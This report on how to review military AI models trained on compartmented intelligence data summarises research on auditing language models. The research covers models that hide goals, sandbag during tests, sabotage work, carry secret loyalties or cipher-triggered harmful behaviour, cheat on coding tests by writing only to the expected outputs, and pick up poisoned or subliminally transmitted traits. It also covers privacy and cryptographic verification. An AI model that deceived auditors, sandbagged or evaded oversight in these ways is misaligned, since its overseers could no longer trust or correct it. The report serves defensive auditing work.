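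Borrowing a reviewer from another program looks attractive because few people have the necessary skills, and the lender has already paid for the reviewer's clearance and training. But the lender loses an engineer and will want that engineer back. If two programs regularly review each other, each has a reason to be lenient and expect the same in return. A third program could supply the reviewer so that no two programs review each other, but that takes more coordination among people who may not be allowed to know that the other programs exist.

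A cadre and project auditors could also be combined. The cadre would review the weekly changes, and once a year GAO would re-examine a sample of its decisions, including some that the cadre had approved without comment. GAO's slowness would do less harm here if the program kept the old versions of the data and the model. The yearly audit would add a few more readers, and somebody would have to arrange their access in advance, or the auditors could spend the whole first year waiting for documents.

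### Capture and espionage

The usual objection to a small cadre is that the programs will capture it. Reviewers who meet the same managers every week may start to see problems as the managers do, and they will know that being seen as difficult could lose them cooperation. The auditors who missed the A-12's overpayments might be an example, although carelessness would explain that failure equally well.

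Fixed terms would make capture less likely, since a reviewer who leaves after three years has less time to grow close to a program. But rotation increases the number of people who know the secrets. Filling twelve posts on three-year terms would take 48 people over twelve years, compared with twelve if everyone stayed. Those who left would still remember what they had read, even if some of it went out of date.

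Another response is to let the cadre stay longer but make its decisions visible to someone else. Each reviewer could record every objection in a log that the program cannot edit, with a copy to the inspector general. An outsider with only the log could see if one reviewer approved every dataset while a colleague regularly found faults in similar ones, and could ask why. Finding out which reviewer was right would require the records.

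The testing office's recent history suggests that staff cuts may be a greater danger than capture. Its staff kept raising problems, and the defense secretary cut most of their posts. The office was independent by law and its director reported to Congress, but it depended on the department for its budget. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work, but the lawmakers argued in their August letter that the Pentagon was not doing so. An AI cadre would need firmer protection, such as a minimum staff size set by law, and would still need the secure rooms and data connections.

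The other objection is that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to recruit someone who could read several secret programs. A cadre of twelve would add to the list of targets, but it would not be the first group to present this risk. Some Pentagon officials can already see every special access program in the department, and the engineers who train a model have at least as much access to its data as a reviewer would.

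The Pentagon can also limit what a reviewer could steal. Reviewers could work in pairs, in a room where devices are banned, on computers that log every search and cannot print or copy files. They could then take out only what they remembered, which might include a few important facts but not a million records or a model's weights. In the hypothetical case, the most important fact about the human source is their name. A reviewer judging the source's honesty would need the 500 reports and the source's past record, but could often work with a code number instead of the name. This would protect the source only partly, because an attentive reader might still work out from the reports who had written them.

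## Experiments on what reviewers find with and without the training data

Getting a reviewer into a compartment is slow and adds risk, so a program has good reason to ask how much worse the review would be without the records. Researchers have studied this by training a fault into an unclassified model, then asking people or AI systems that have not been told what the fault is to find it. In the most direct comparison, an AI auditor recognised corrupted models in 1.4% of its audits when it could only question them, and in 56.2% when it could also read the training data and use several other tools. The data help mainly because the auditor learns from them what to ask about, but some faults are hard to find even with access to all the records.

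### A hidden goal and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed testing reviewers with an "auditing game", in which one team trains a model with a known fault and other teams look for it. They gave their model a goal connected with reward hacking and trained it to keep that goal secret. Reward hacking means earning high scores from whatever grades a model without doing what its developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

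Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and the players can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Researchers can rerun the game with AI agents as often as they like, because each run starts without knowledge of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the Marks game. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal calculations. A single agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

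Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed it. A reviewer who could only chat with the model would have had little reason to bring up bottled water. The success rates may be inflated, though, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them.

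### What reading the data adds

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of the training data separately from that of the other tools. They fine-tuned eight models using published attacks that make a model give harmful answers, and five models on harmless data. All eight attack datasets could get past automated content filters. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, examined each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The researchers then calculated how many attacks the auditor would catch at different false alarm rates.

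| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test of the model | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The data, questions and a safety test that the auditor could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
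| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own because many of the corrupted models misbehaved only under particular conditions. One gave harmful answers only to questions written in a cipher. An auditor that could read the training data learned the cipher from a few examples, wrote a harmful question in it and decoded the model's reply. Without the data, the auditor would have had to guess both that there was a cipher and what it was.

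The data were much less useful on their own. At a 1% false-alarm rate, reading them was only slightly better than running the standard safety test, which requires no data. The large gains came when the auditor could form a suspicion from the data and then design a test of the model to check it. A program that showed its reviewer the records but not the model would therefore also lose much of the benefit.

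The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single audit. Removing the ability to run code from the full set of tools cut the share of attacks caught from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but hardly changed it at 5%. Some of the false alarms were also defensible, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Still, questions alone caught the smallest share of attacks at every false-alarm rate.

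A fabricated intelligence report would be harder to catch than these attacks. An auditor can recognise instructions for a crime as harmful as soon as the model produces them, but if the human source in the hypothetical case invented a missile test, the model's answer about it would look like any other. The experiment did not cover this kind of fault, but questioning the model would probably do even less to expose it. Reading the report would help only a reviewer who knew enough about the source, or about missiles, to doubt it.

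### Better tools without the data

If the training records must stay closed, better tools for examining the model might compensate. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

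With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, and a reviewer of a military model would not know which group it resembled.

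Sheshadri and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the fact that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. One of their models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool showed the auditor signs related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Training data full of such cheating would have been a better clue.

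In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much hints help an auditor find a model's secret loyalty. They trained models to secretly favour one politician, but only in conversations with a certain kind of user, then questioned the models in five ways. These methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, and still nothing when the auditor also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in five of 30 attempts, and most of the others did worse.

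Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the training data was bad, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were bad. When about 3% was bad, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was bad. These counts are small, but one bad record is enough to start an investigation. Bad records were also fairly common in these experiments. In the hypothetical case, a random sample of 100 records would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the source's 250 fabrications.

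The most helpful hint in this experiment was the name of the person the model favoured. For a model trained on one source's false reports, the equivalent hint might be who the source is or what they reported on. Reviewers with lower clearance are the least likely to know this.

Human experts have also struggled without the training data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at Britain's AI Security Institute with two partner organisations. Reviewers received five models without knowing how they had been trained. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid what they could do during tests. After 160 person-hours, the reviewers had identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly classified the remaining three as sandbagging.

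The reviewers then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models further. Training on a single correct example was enough to make a sandbagging model show its full ability, and the reviewers found the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so they still classified only two of the five models correctly. The game does not measure how much the training data would have helped, because no group played with it and the other team had designed the models to fool the reviewers. It does show that reviewers who have only the model can make serious errors of two kinds, missing sandbagging models and flagging honest ones. False alarms also threaten the reviewer's authority, since a second reviewer who vetoed three sound models would soon have trouble keeping the power to veto.

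In an easier test with a better result, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A human researcher then read the auditor's reports and some of the conversations, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

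On its own, the AI auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, and had usually scored those individual conversations correctly. The auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into average scores and a written summary. The human found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A reviewer who received only the averages would have cleared two saboteurs.

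More recent work has not found a reliable substitute for the data, and better tools so far recover only part of what a reviewer loses without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an AI auditor on clinical models with planted biases. Three methods that use a model's internals all helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. The auditors in most of these experiments were models from 2025. Stronger auditors may be better at thinking of the right question, but the models under review are also improving and may become better at hiding a fault.

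Few outside reviewers have had even these tools. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors of unreleased commercial models could generally only question them. A military program that let its reviewer examine the weights would give more access than most AI companies did at the time.

### Faults that reviewers can miss with full access

A reviewer who is allowed to read everything still has to find the bad records. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), adding a few malicious documents to the training data to create a hidden fault. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to create the fault at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest,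 yet 250 documents still worked when they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A program therefore cannot assume that a larger dataset makes a few bad records harmless. In one set of tests, however, later training on clean data weakened the fault, so a model that takes in new reports every week might gradually lose some faults.

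The human source in the hypothetical case also supplied 250 false reports, but the match is a coincidence. The malicious documents all taught the model the same simple behaviour, whereas a fabricator might invent 250 unrelated stories. The two cases would be more alike if the source repeated one false claim in every report. Either way, a reviewer should not ignore a source just because it supplied 0.05% of the records.

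Other data look harmless however carefully an analyst reads them. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes came to prefer cats too. Data of this kind were the hardest for the auditor that Egler and colleagues tested.

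The same thing can happen with ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model could pass on its liking for an animal to a second model that learned from its faithful paraphrases of text on other subjects. In one test, the second model's preference for dolphins rose by about 18 percentage points even though the text it learned from contradicted that preference. A trait may therefore spread even if every record that mentions it is removed.

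But the effect seems to be fragile. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. It also usually faded when the model's background instructions in use differed from those in training. Most of the evidence comes from cases where both models started as copies of the same model, and results for pairs of different models are mixed. Still, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, which they trained through a service whose exact methods are not public.

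Military programs would have to consider this risk if they used AI models to translate intercepts or summarise reports, and then trained a related model on the results. A reviewer could deal with much of it without reading the records. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote them. With a signed log of which model translated each intercept, the reviewer would know what to test. It may also become possible to detect hidden traits directly from the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the changes such data would make to a model's weights correlate with the hidden trait, though they present this as a promising lead rather than a finished method.

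### Giving a less-cleared reviewer only the model

A program might accept a weaker review to keep the records secret. It could give the finished model to a specialist who has a clearance but no access to the compartments. Whether this protects the source depends on how much of the training text the specialist could recover from the model.

In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues measured this for a collection of mathematical documents. They took 10,000 documents from the training data, gave the model the opening words of each and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as recovered if any of the ten was at least 90% similar to the original. The table applies their rates to the human source's 500 reports.

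| Model | Documents recovered | Equivalent number of the source's 500 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the collection | 0.1% | 0 or 1 |
| Trained on the collection and other data in separate parts, then combined | 0.7% | 3 or 4 |
| Trained further on the collection alone, with three passes through it | 1.6% | 8 |
| Deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, with 100 passes | 60% | 300 |

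The model in the first row was not trained on the documents, so its 0.1% reflects text that is easy to predict. The large jump in the last row suggests that repeating documents in training is dangerous. If the training team counted each of the source's reports twenty times, the reports would appear in training more often than in the 1.6% case but less often than in the 60% case, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two.

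These rates could overstate the danger, because the researchers already had the opening words of each document. A specialist who had never seen the source's reports would have to guess how they began. But the rates could also understate it, because the test counted only near copies, and a model can reveal a secret without reproducing a whole report. One sentence naming the ministry where the source works might be enough for the source's government to find them.

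A competent reviewer would also be unusually good at extracting secrets from the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. When they used it on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, the model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. Their statements revealed a pattern in the training data, and the auditor then worked out the hidden behaviour. On a military model, the same tool might produce imaginary reports from an official in a particular foreign ministry. Examining a fine-tuned model's internals can also reveal the subject of its training data.

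Giving a less-cleared reviewer the model alone is therefore a poor compromise. Without the data, the reviewer would miss many faults, and the methods most likely to find the rest could expose the data anyway. The program could allow only a limited number of logged questions, but that would leave the reviewer with the method that caught 1.4% of the attacks. The program could also add random noise during training to limit what the model retains about any one record, which Shi and colleagues recommend for sensitive data.

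### A separate module for each compartment

Another approach is to give each compartment of secret data its own part of the model. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to build a model together without sharing their data. It is a "mixture of experts", a model with several modules and a router that chooses which of them to use for each piece of text. Developers normally train the modules together on pooled data, but in FlexOlmo each organisation trains its own module separately on its own data.

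The developers first train a model on public data and give every data owner a copy. Each owner adds a new module and trains it on their own data, while the public parts stay frozen. Because every new module is trained to work with the same frozen model, the modules can work with one another later. The owners then hand over their modules, along with a set of numbers that the router uses to send each module the kind of text it suits. The developers join the modules into a single model, and nobody needs to see all the data. Detaching a module later removes the influence of its data.

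Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, computer code and academic papers. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. In a smaller comparison with three of the seven datasets, the combined model scored 47.8. A conventional model scored 51.5 when trained on all the same data with about twice as much computing, and 46.3 when trained on half the data with equal computing. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced quality a little. When the researchers detached the news module, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

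In the hypothetical case, the program could train one module on the intercepts, one on the satellite reports and one on the agents' reports. The engineers and the reviewer for each module would need access to only one compartment. Analysts could use only the modules they were approved to use. This would preserve some of the compartmentation that Brian Raymond feared a shared model would destroy. If the human source turned out to be a fabricator, the program could detach the agents' module at once and retrain it while the other two stayed in use.

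Detaching that module would also remove what the model had learned from every other agent. A module for each source would be more precise, but a single source supplies far too little text. Each FlexOlmo module was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If an intelligence report has about 1,000 tokens, the source's 500 reports contain about half a million tokens, 100,000 times fewer than that. Even the full million records would contain only about a billion, so FlexOlmo's results may not apply to a dataset this small.

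GRAM, a newer method described by Anthropic, builds the modules during a single training run. It adds groups of artificial neurons to every layer of a model, with one group for each category of dangerous knowledge. Data from a category change only that category's group, which developers can later switch off. According to *Modular pretraining enables access control*, one GRAM model could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of data. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the work is preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. GRAM would suit compartments less well than FlexOlmo if the single training run required all the secret data in one place, because the engineers running it might then need access to all of that data.

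Reviewing modules separately leaves a gap, because a combined model can behave differently from any of its parts. FlexOlmo's results include a harmless example. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7. Models trained further on one of the seven private datasets all did worse, scoring between 40.5 and 64.7, but the combined model scored 70.8. Seven reviewers who each tested the effect of one dataset would all have wrongly expected the combined model to do worse than the public one.

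A harmful combination could escape notice in the same way. For example, a rumour recorded in two compartments could look like two independent confirmations. Someone with access to several compartments would therefore still have to test the combinations. Three modules can form four combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. The program could keep the work manageable by allowing only a few combinations. The reviewer of a combination might also need to read less than someone reviewing a pooled dataset, because the reviewer could question the combined model and then ask to see only the records that bear on a suspicious answer.

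With three compartments, the program would need three reviewers who each knew one compartment's secrets, and at least one more who could look across all three. That would reduce what most of the reviewers could betray, but it would require at least four competent reviewers, and the program may struggle to find even one.

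## What summary statistics and cryptographic proofs can show

A program could give an outside reviewer summary statistics about its records, or cryptographic proofs of how it used them, instead of letting another person read them. Statistics can expose faults that run through much of a dataset, and proofs can stop a program from secretly swapping one dataset for another. Neither helps much in the hypothetical case, where one human source supplied 500 of the 1,000,000 records and made up 250 of them. A summary that hides whether the source exists must also hide most of the evidence that the source lied. A proof that a model was trained on certain records doesn't show whether those records are true.

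### What tables of counts can reveal

The simplest summary is a set of tables counting the records by source type, date, label and labeling analyst. A reviewer could learn a good deal from these tables without access to the compartments. If the dataset has no intercepts for one March, someone may have lost a month of data. If one analyst labeled 40% of 10,000 convoys as military and the usual rate is 15%, the reviewer would know to ask why. Chance would rarely move the rate by more than a percentage point, so it cannot explain the gap, but the analyst may be careless or may cover a region with more military traffic. A count of exact duplicates would show whether a report entered the dataset twice, though it would miss a rumor that two compartments recorded in different words.

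The 250 fabrications would not show up in the weekly totals. Suppose agents supplied 300,000 of the records over five years, or about 1,150 a week. If the reports arrived independently, the weekly total would typically vary by about 34 in either direction, while the fabrications would add only about one report a week.

More detailed tables would show that the source exists, but its existence is secret. If agents had sent no reports on a certain ministry for years and then began sending two a week, a reader could guess that someone there had started to spy. Tables that look harmless individually can reveal the same thing when a reader subtracts last week's figures from this week's. Even then, the reader would not learn that half of the reports were false.

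### How many records a reviewer would have to read

A reviewer who is read in could check a random sample instead. If m of the N records are bad and the reviewer reads n of them, each bad record has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about:

1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If 250 of a million records are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000. At two minutes each, that would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

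The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every fabrication on sight. A reviewer who recognised only half of them would have to read about 24,000 records, which would take about 800 hours. Reviewers who knew little about the source's ministry might recognise far fewer.

Nuclear inspectors plan their samples in a similar way. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. The agency therefore knows how large a problem it has to detect. Intelligence has no such threshold, since a single unreliable report did harm in the British dossier. A reviewer would have to read 950,000 of a million records to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one, which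 would take about 15 years.

A reviewer who suspected the source and could identify its 500 reports would avoid nearly all of this work, because reading five of them would give a 97% chance of drawing at least one fabrication. Without a suspect, the reviewer would have to check every source. If 2,000 sources had supplied 500 records each, reading five from each would mean reading 10,000 records, hardly fewer than the random sample.

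### Differential privacy

A summary could help the reviewer decide which source to suspect if it revealed something about individual sources without exposing them. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a published result can depend on any one contributor. The US Census Bureau used it to protect people's answers in the 2020 census.

To apply it here, call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the records of one source, up to a maximum of 500. The source may be missing from one of the datasets, or may have supplied different reports. Let M be the method that turns a dataset into a summary, with some randomness built in. M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible summaries:

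P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that officials choose. If ε is zero, the records don't affect how likely any given summary is, so the summary is useless. A larger ε allows a more informative summary but protects each source less.

Programs usually meet the limit by adding random noise. If one source can change a count by up to 500, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, with a scale of 500/ε. When ε is 1, the noise raises or lowers the count by more than 347 half the time. Noise of that size would hardly matter to a count of 300,000 agents' reports, but it would obscure a change of 250.

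### Why hiding the source also hides the lies

A cleverer summary cannot escape this problem. Suppose that the reviewer has some rule for raising an alarm after reading the summary. Let a be the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance of an alarm if all the source's reports are honest. The test's power is the chance of an alarm if 250 of them are fabricated. The honest and the partly fabricated datasets are neighbours, because they differ only in one source's records. The summaries that trigger an alarm form a set S, so the definition gives:

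power ≤ a × e^ε

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, credit this result to the statisticians Wasserman and Zhou. It holds for every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet. With ε at 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power cannot exceed 13.6%. A reviewer who ignored the summary and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%.

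For a power of 90%, e^ε must be at least 18, so ε must be at least 2.89. But a reader's odds that a particular source exists could then also shift by as much as 18-fold. The last column of the table is for a foreign intelligence officer who initially believes there is a 5% chance that a ministry contains an American agent.

| ε | Highest power with 5% false alarms | Highest power with 1% false alarms | Largest shift in the odds that a source exists | A 5% suspicion could rise to |
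|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 1.6% | 1.6-fold | 8% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 2.7% | 2.7-fold | 13% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 7.4% | 7.4-fold | 28% |
| 2.89 | 90% | 18% | 18-fold | 49% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 54.6% | 55-fold | 74% |

(With ε at 4 and 5% false alarms, the limit comes from a companion inequality about the cases in which no alarm sounds: power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − a).)

An officer who thought there was a 50% chance that the ministry held a spy would probably start an investigation, so a program manager is unlikely to accept an ε of 2.89. The Census Bureau accepted a fairly loose limit in 2020, under a different version of the definition, but exposing a census answer is seldom fatal, while exposing a spy can be. Kifer and his co-authors calculate that under the Bureau's limit, a worst-case test of one person's census record, with 5% false alarms, could reach a power of 74%.

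### What the limit assumes

The detection limit assumes that the reviewer has only the summary. The formula does not account for other helpful information, such as a tip from another agency that the source is unreliable.

It also assumes that all the fabrications come from one source. If three sources had fabricated reports, the limit on power would depend on 3ε instead of ε, and at ε = 1 the highest possible power would rise from 13.6% to about 95%. Faults that affect many sources are even easier to find. *The Test of Tests* (2023) presents a general method for making statistical tests private and reports that, at ε = 1, a private test needs at most about five times as much data to match an ordinary test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. A private summary could still expose faulty translation software that had damaged reports from hundreds of sources.

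The figures in the table are best cases for the reviewer. The program could reach them only by designing the whole summary to test whether this one source was lying. Ordinary tables of counts split ε among many questions, so each answer is noisier.

Repeated summaries make the problem worse, because their values of ε add up. If the program released one every week and capped the total at 2.89 for the year, each summary could use only about 0.056. At a 5% false alarm rate, no test of a single week's summary could then have a power above 5.3%. The reviewer could combine the summaries, but might have to wait a year for enough evidence while analysts kept using the model.

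Differential privacy also protects the source incompletely, because it limits only what a reader can learn from the source's own records. If the intercepts in the dataset include a conversation between two foreign officials about a leak from their ministry, a summary of the intercepts could reveal the source without using any of the source's reports.

A value of ε is meaningless unless the program also states what the value applies to. Many systems protect a single record. If ε is 1 for each record, it could reach 500 for a source with 500 records, which is no protection. NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Its March 2025 guidelines are meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims.

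### Protecting only genuine sources

*Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, calls fraud detection and differential privacy "intrinsically conflicting" because fraud detection looks for unusual records and differential privacy conceals them. *DPOAD* (2022), which proposes a method for finding anomalies in outsourced data, notes that earlier work had handled this conflict by relaxing the definition of privacy, usually in ways that suited only a limited range of cases.

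One relaxation fits the hypothetical case well. In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) asked how an intelligence agency could search a social network for terrorists without exposing ordinary citizens. They kept the inequality but redefined neighbours as datasets that differ only in a protected person's data. Their method adds noise to a score of how closely each person is connected to known terrorists, then uses the noisy scores to decide whom to investigate next. It publishes only the names of the terrorists it finds. In simulations on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search with no privacy protection.

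A program could protect genuine sources in the same way and leave fabricators unprotected. Software would score each source for signs of fabrication, add noise to the scores, and give investigators a list of code numbers to check in order. The outside reviewer would be told only about the fabricators. The detection limit would no longer apply to fabricators, so the reviewer could learn exactly how many false reports they had supplied.

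Protecting genuine sources this way requires a reliable means of telling them from fabricators. Kearns and colleagues assume that an investigation takes resources but always gives the right answer. For an intelligence source, an investigator would have to read the reports, compare them with other evidence and decide whether the source was genuine. The investigator would need access to the compartments and the competence to recognise a lie, and would be doing most of the work intended for the second reviewer. If the investigator mistook a genuine agent for a fabricator, the agent would lose the protection.

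A source who fabricates some reports may still deserve protection. The source in the hypothetical case committed treason by telling the truth in 250 reports, and inventing the other 250 would hardly make the source's government more forgiving.

A program could also divide the records instead of the sources, giving the reviewer all the harmless ones and holding back the rest, but the reviewer could then infer that any missing record was secret. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this inference an exclusion attack and describes a defence in which some harmless records are also held back at random. With ε at 1, the program would release about 63% of the harmless records, so a missing record might be either harmless or secret. The reviewer could check labels in the released records but would see none of the source's reports.

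### Fixing the dataset with a commitment

Cryptography can reduce how much the reviewer has to trust the program's account of what it did. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint that ties the program to a dataset's exact contents without revealing them.

Commitments often rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The program first attaches a secret random number to each record, so that nobody can confirm a guess about a record by hashing the guess. It then hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A million records take 20 rounds of pairing, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.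 The program gives the reviewer only the final hash.

Later, the program can open the commitment for a single record by showing an authorised reader the record, its random number and 20 other hashes from the tree (640 bytes of hashes). The reader then recalculates the final hash. If it matches the original, the record was in the dataset when the program made the commitment.

Random sampling depends on this kind of guarantee. Without it, the program could learn which 12,000 records the reviewer wanted and clean up only those. With a commitment, the program locks in the data before the reviewer picks the record numbers. A commitment would also let an auditor who waited 23 months for access, as GAO once did, check that the program still had the dataset it had used two years earlier.

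A program that removed embarrassing records before making the commitment would pass all these checks. So the commitment has to come early, ideally when each record arrives from the agency that collected it.

### Checking that the data produced the model

The reviewer also needs to know that the program trained the model on the committed dataset and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer hand over the data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular points during training. The reviewer then tests whether these are consistent with one another.

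A model does unusually well on records it has just been trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the program claims to have trained on a batch of records between two saved copies of the model, the reviewer can check for this effect, since the second copy should do clearly better on those records than the first. The reviewer can also repeat a short stretch of the training, starting from one saved copy, and check that the result is close to the next.

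The scheme also prevents the trainer from choosing the randomness used in training. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a dishonest trainer could choose both to support a false account of the training. Choi and colleagues calculate both from the hashes of the records, so changing even one record produces a completely different order. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer who uses the prescribed data and algorithm but tampers with the randomness can still plant faults in some kinds of model, and that no efficient test of the finished model can detect them.

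Testing 1% of the records in this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches the reviewer repeats. In experiments on models with up to a billion parameters, the tests exposed several known ways of faking a training history and detected when a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of a batch. But they can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few batches. The main experiment divided training into 18 stretches. If a trainer had hidden extra records in one of them and left no other trace, a reviewer who repeated three at random would have a one-in-six chance of choosing the right one.

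The larger drawback for a secret program is that the reviewer has to see the training data. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so the reviewer would receive only hashes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the program convince a reviewer that it did a calculation correctly without showing anyone the data.

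The program rewrites each training step as a large set of equations and commits to all the values in them, including the records, the weights and the intermediate results. The reviewer then issues random challenges. A method called sumcheck, for example, can check a sum of a million terms in about 20 rounds. In each round, the program answers with a low-degree polynomial, and the reviewer tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. In one recent system, the reviewer picks from about 2^254 possible points, so a false answer has almost no chance of passing. A hash function can supply the challenges instead, so the program can produce the whole proof without waiting for a reviewer.

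Systems of this kind prove different things. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of low-rank fine-tuning, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers low-rank fine-tuning, but combines the proofs of all the steps into one. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proves the training of smaller models and then lets an auditor ask agreed questions about the hidden data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. They instead prove a finished model's score on texts that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights.

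| System | Models | Time or cost to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds for a step on one record, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Size not stated | 17 to 31 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens | About 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Small image classifiers and recommender systems | From $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommender system | About 0.01 seconds per proof |
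| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations on a 512-token text | Under 0.5 seconds |

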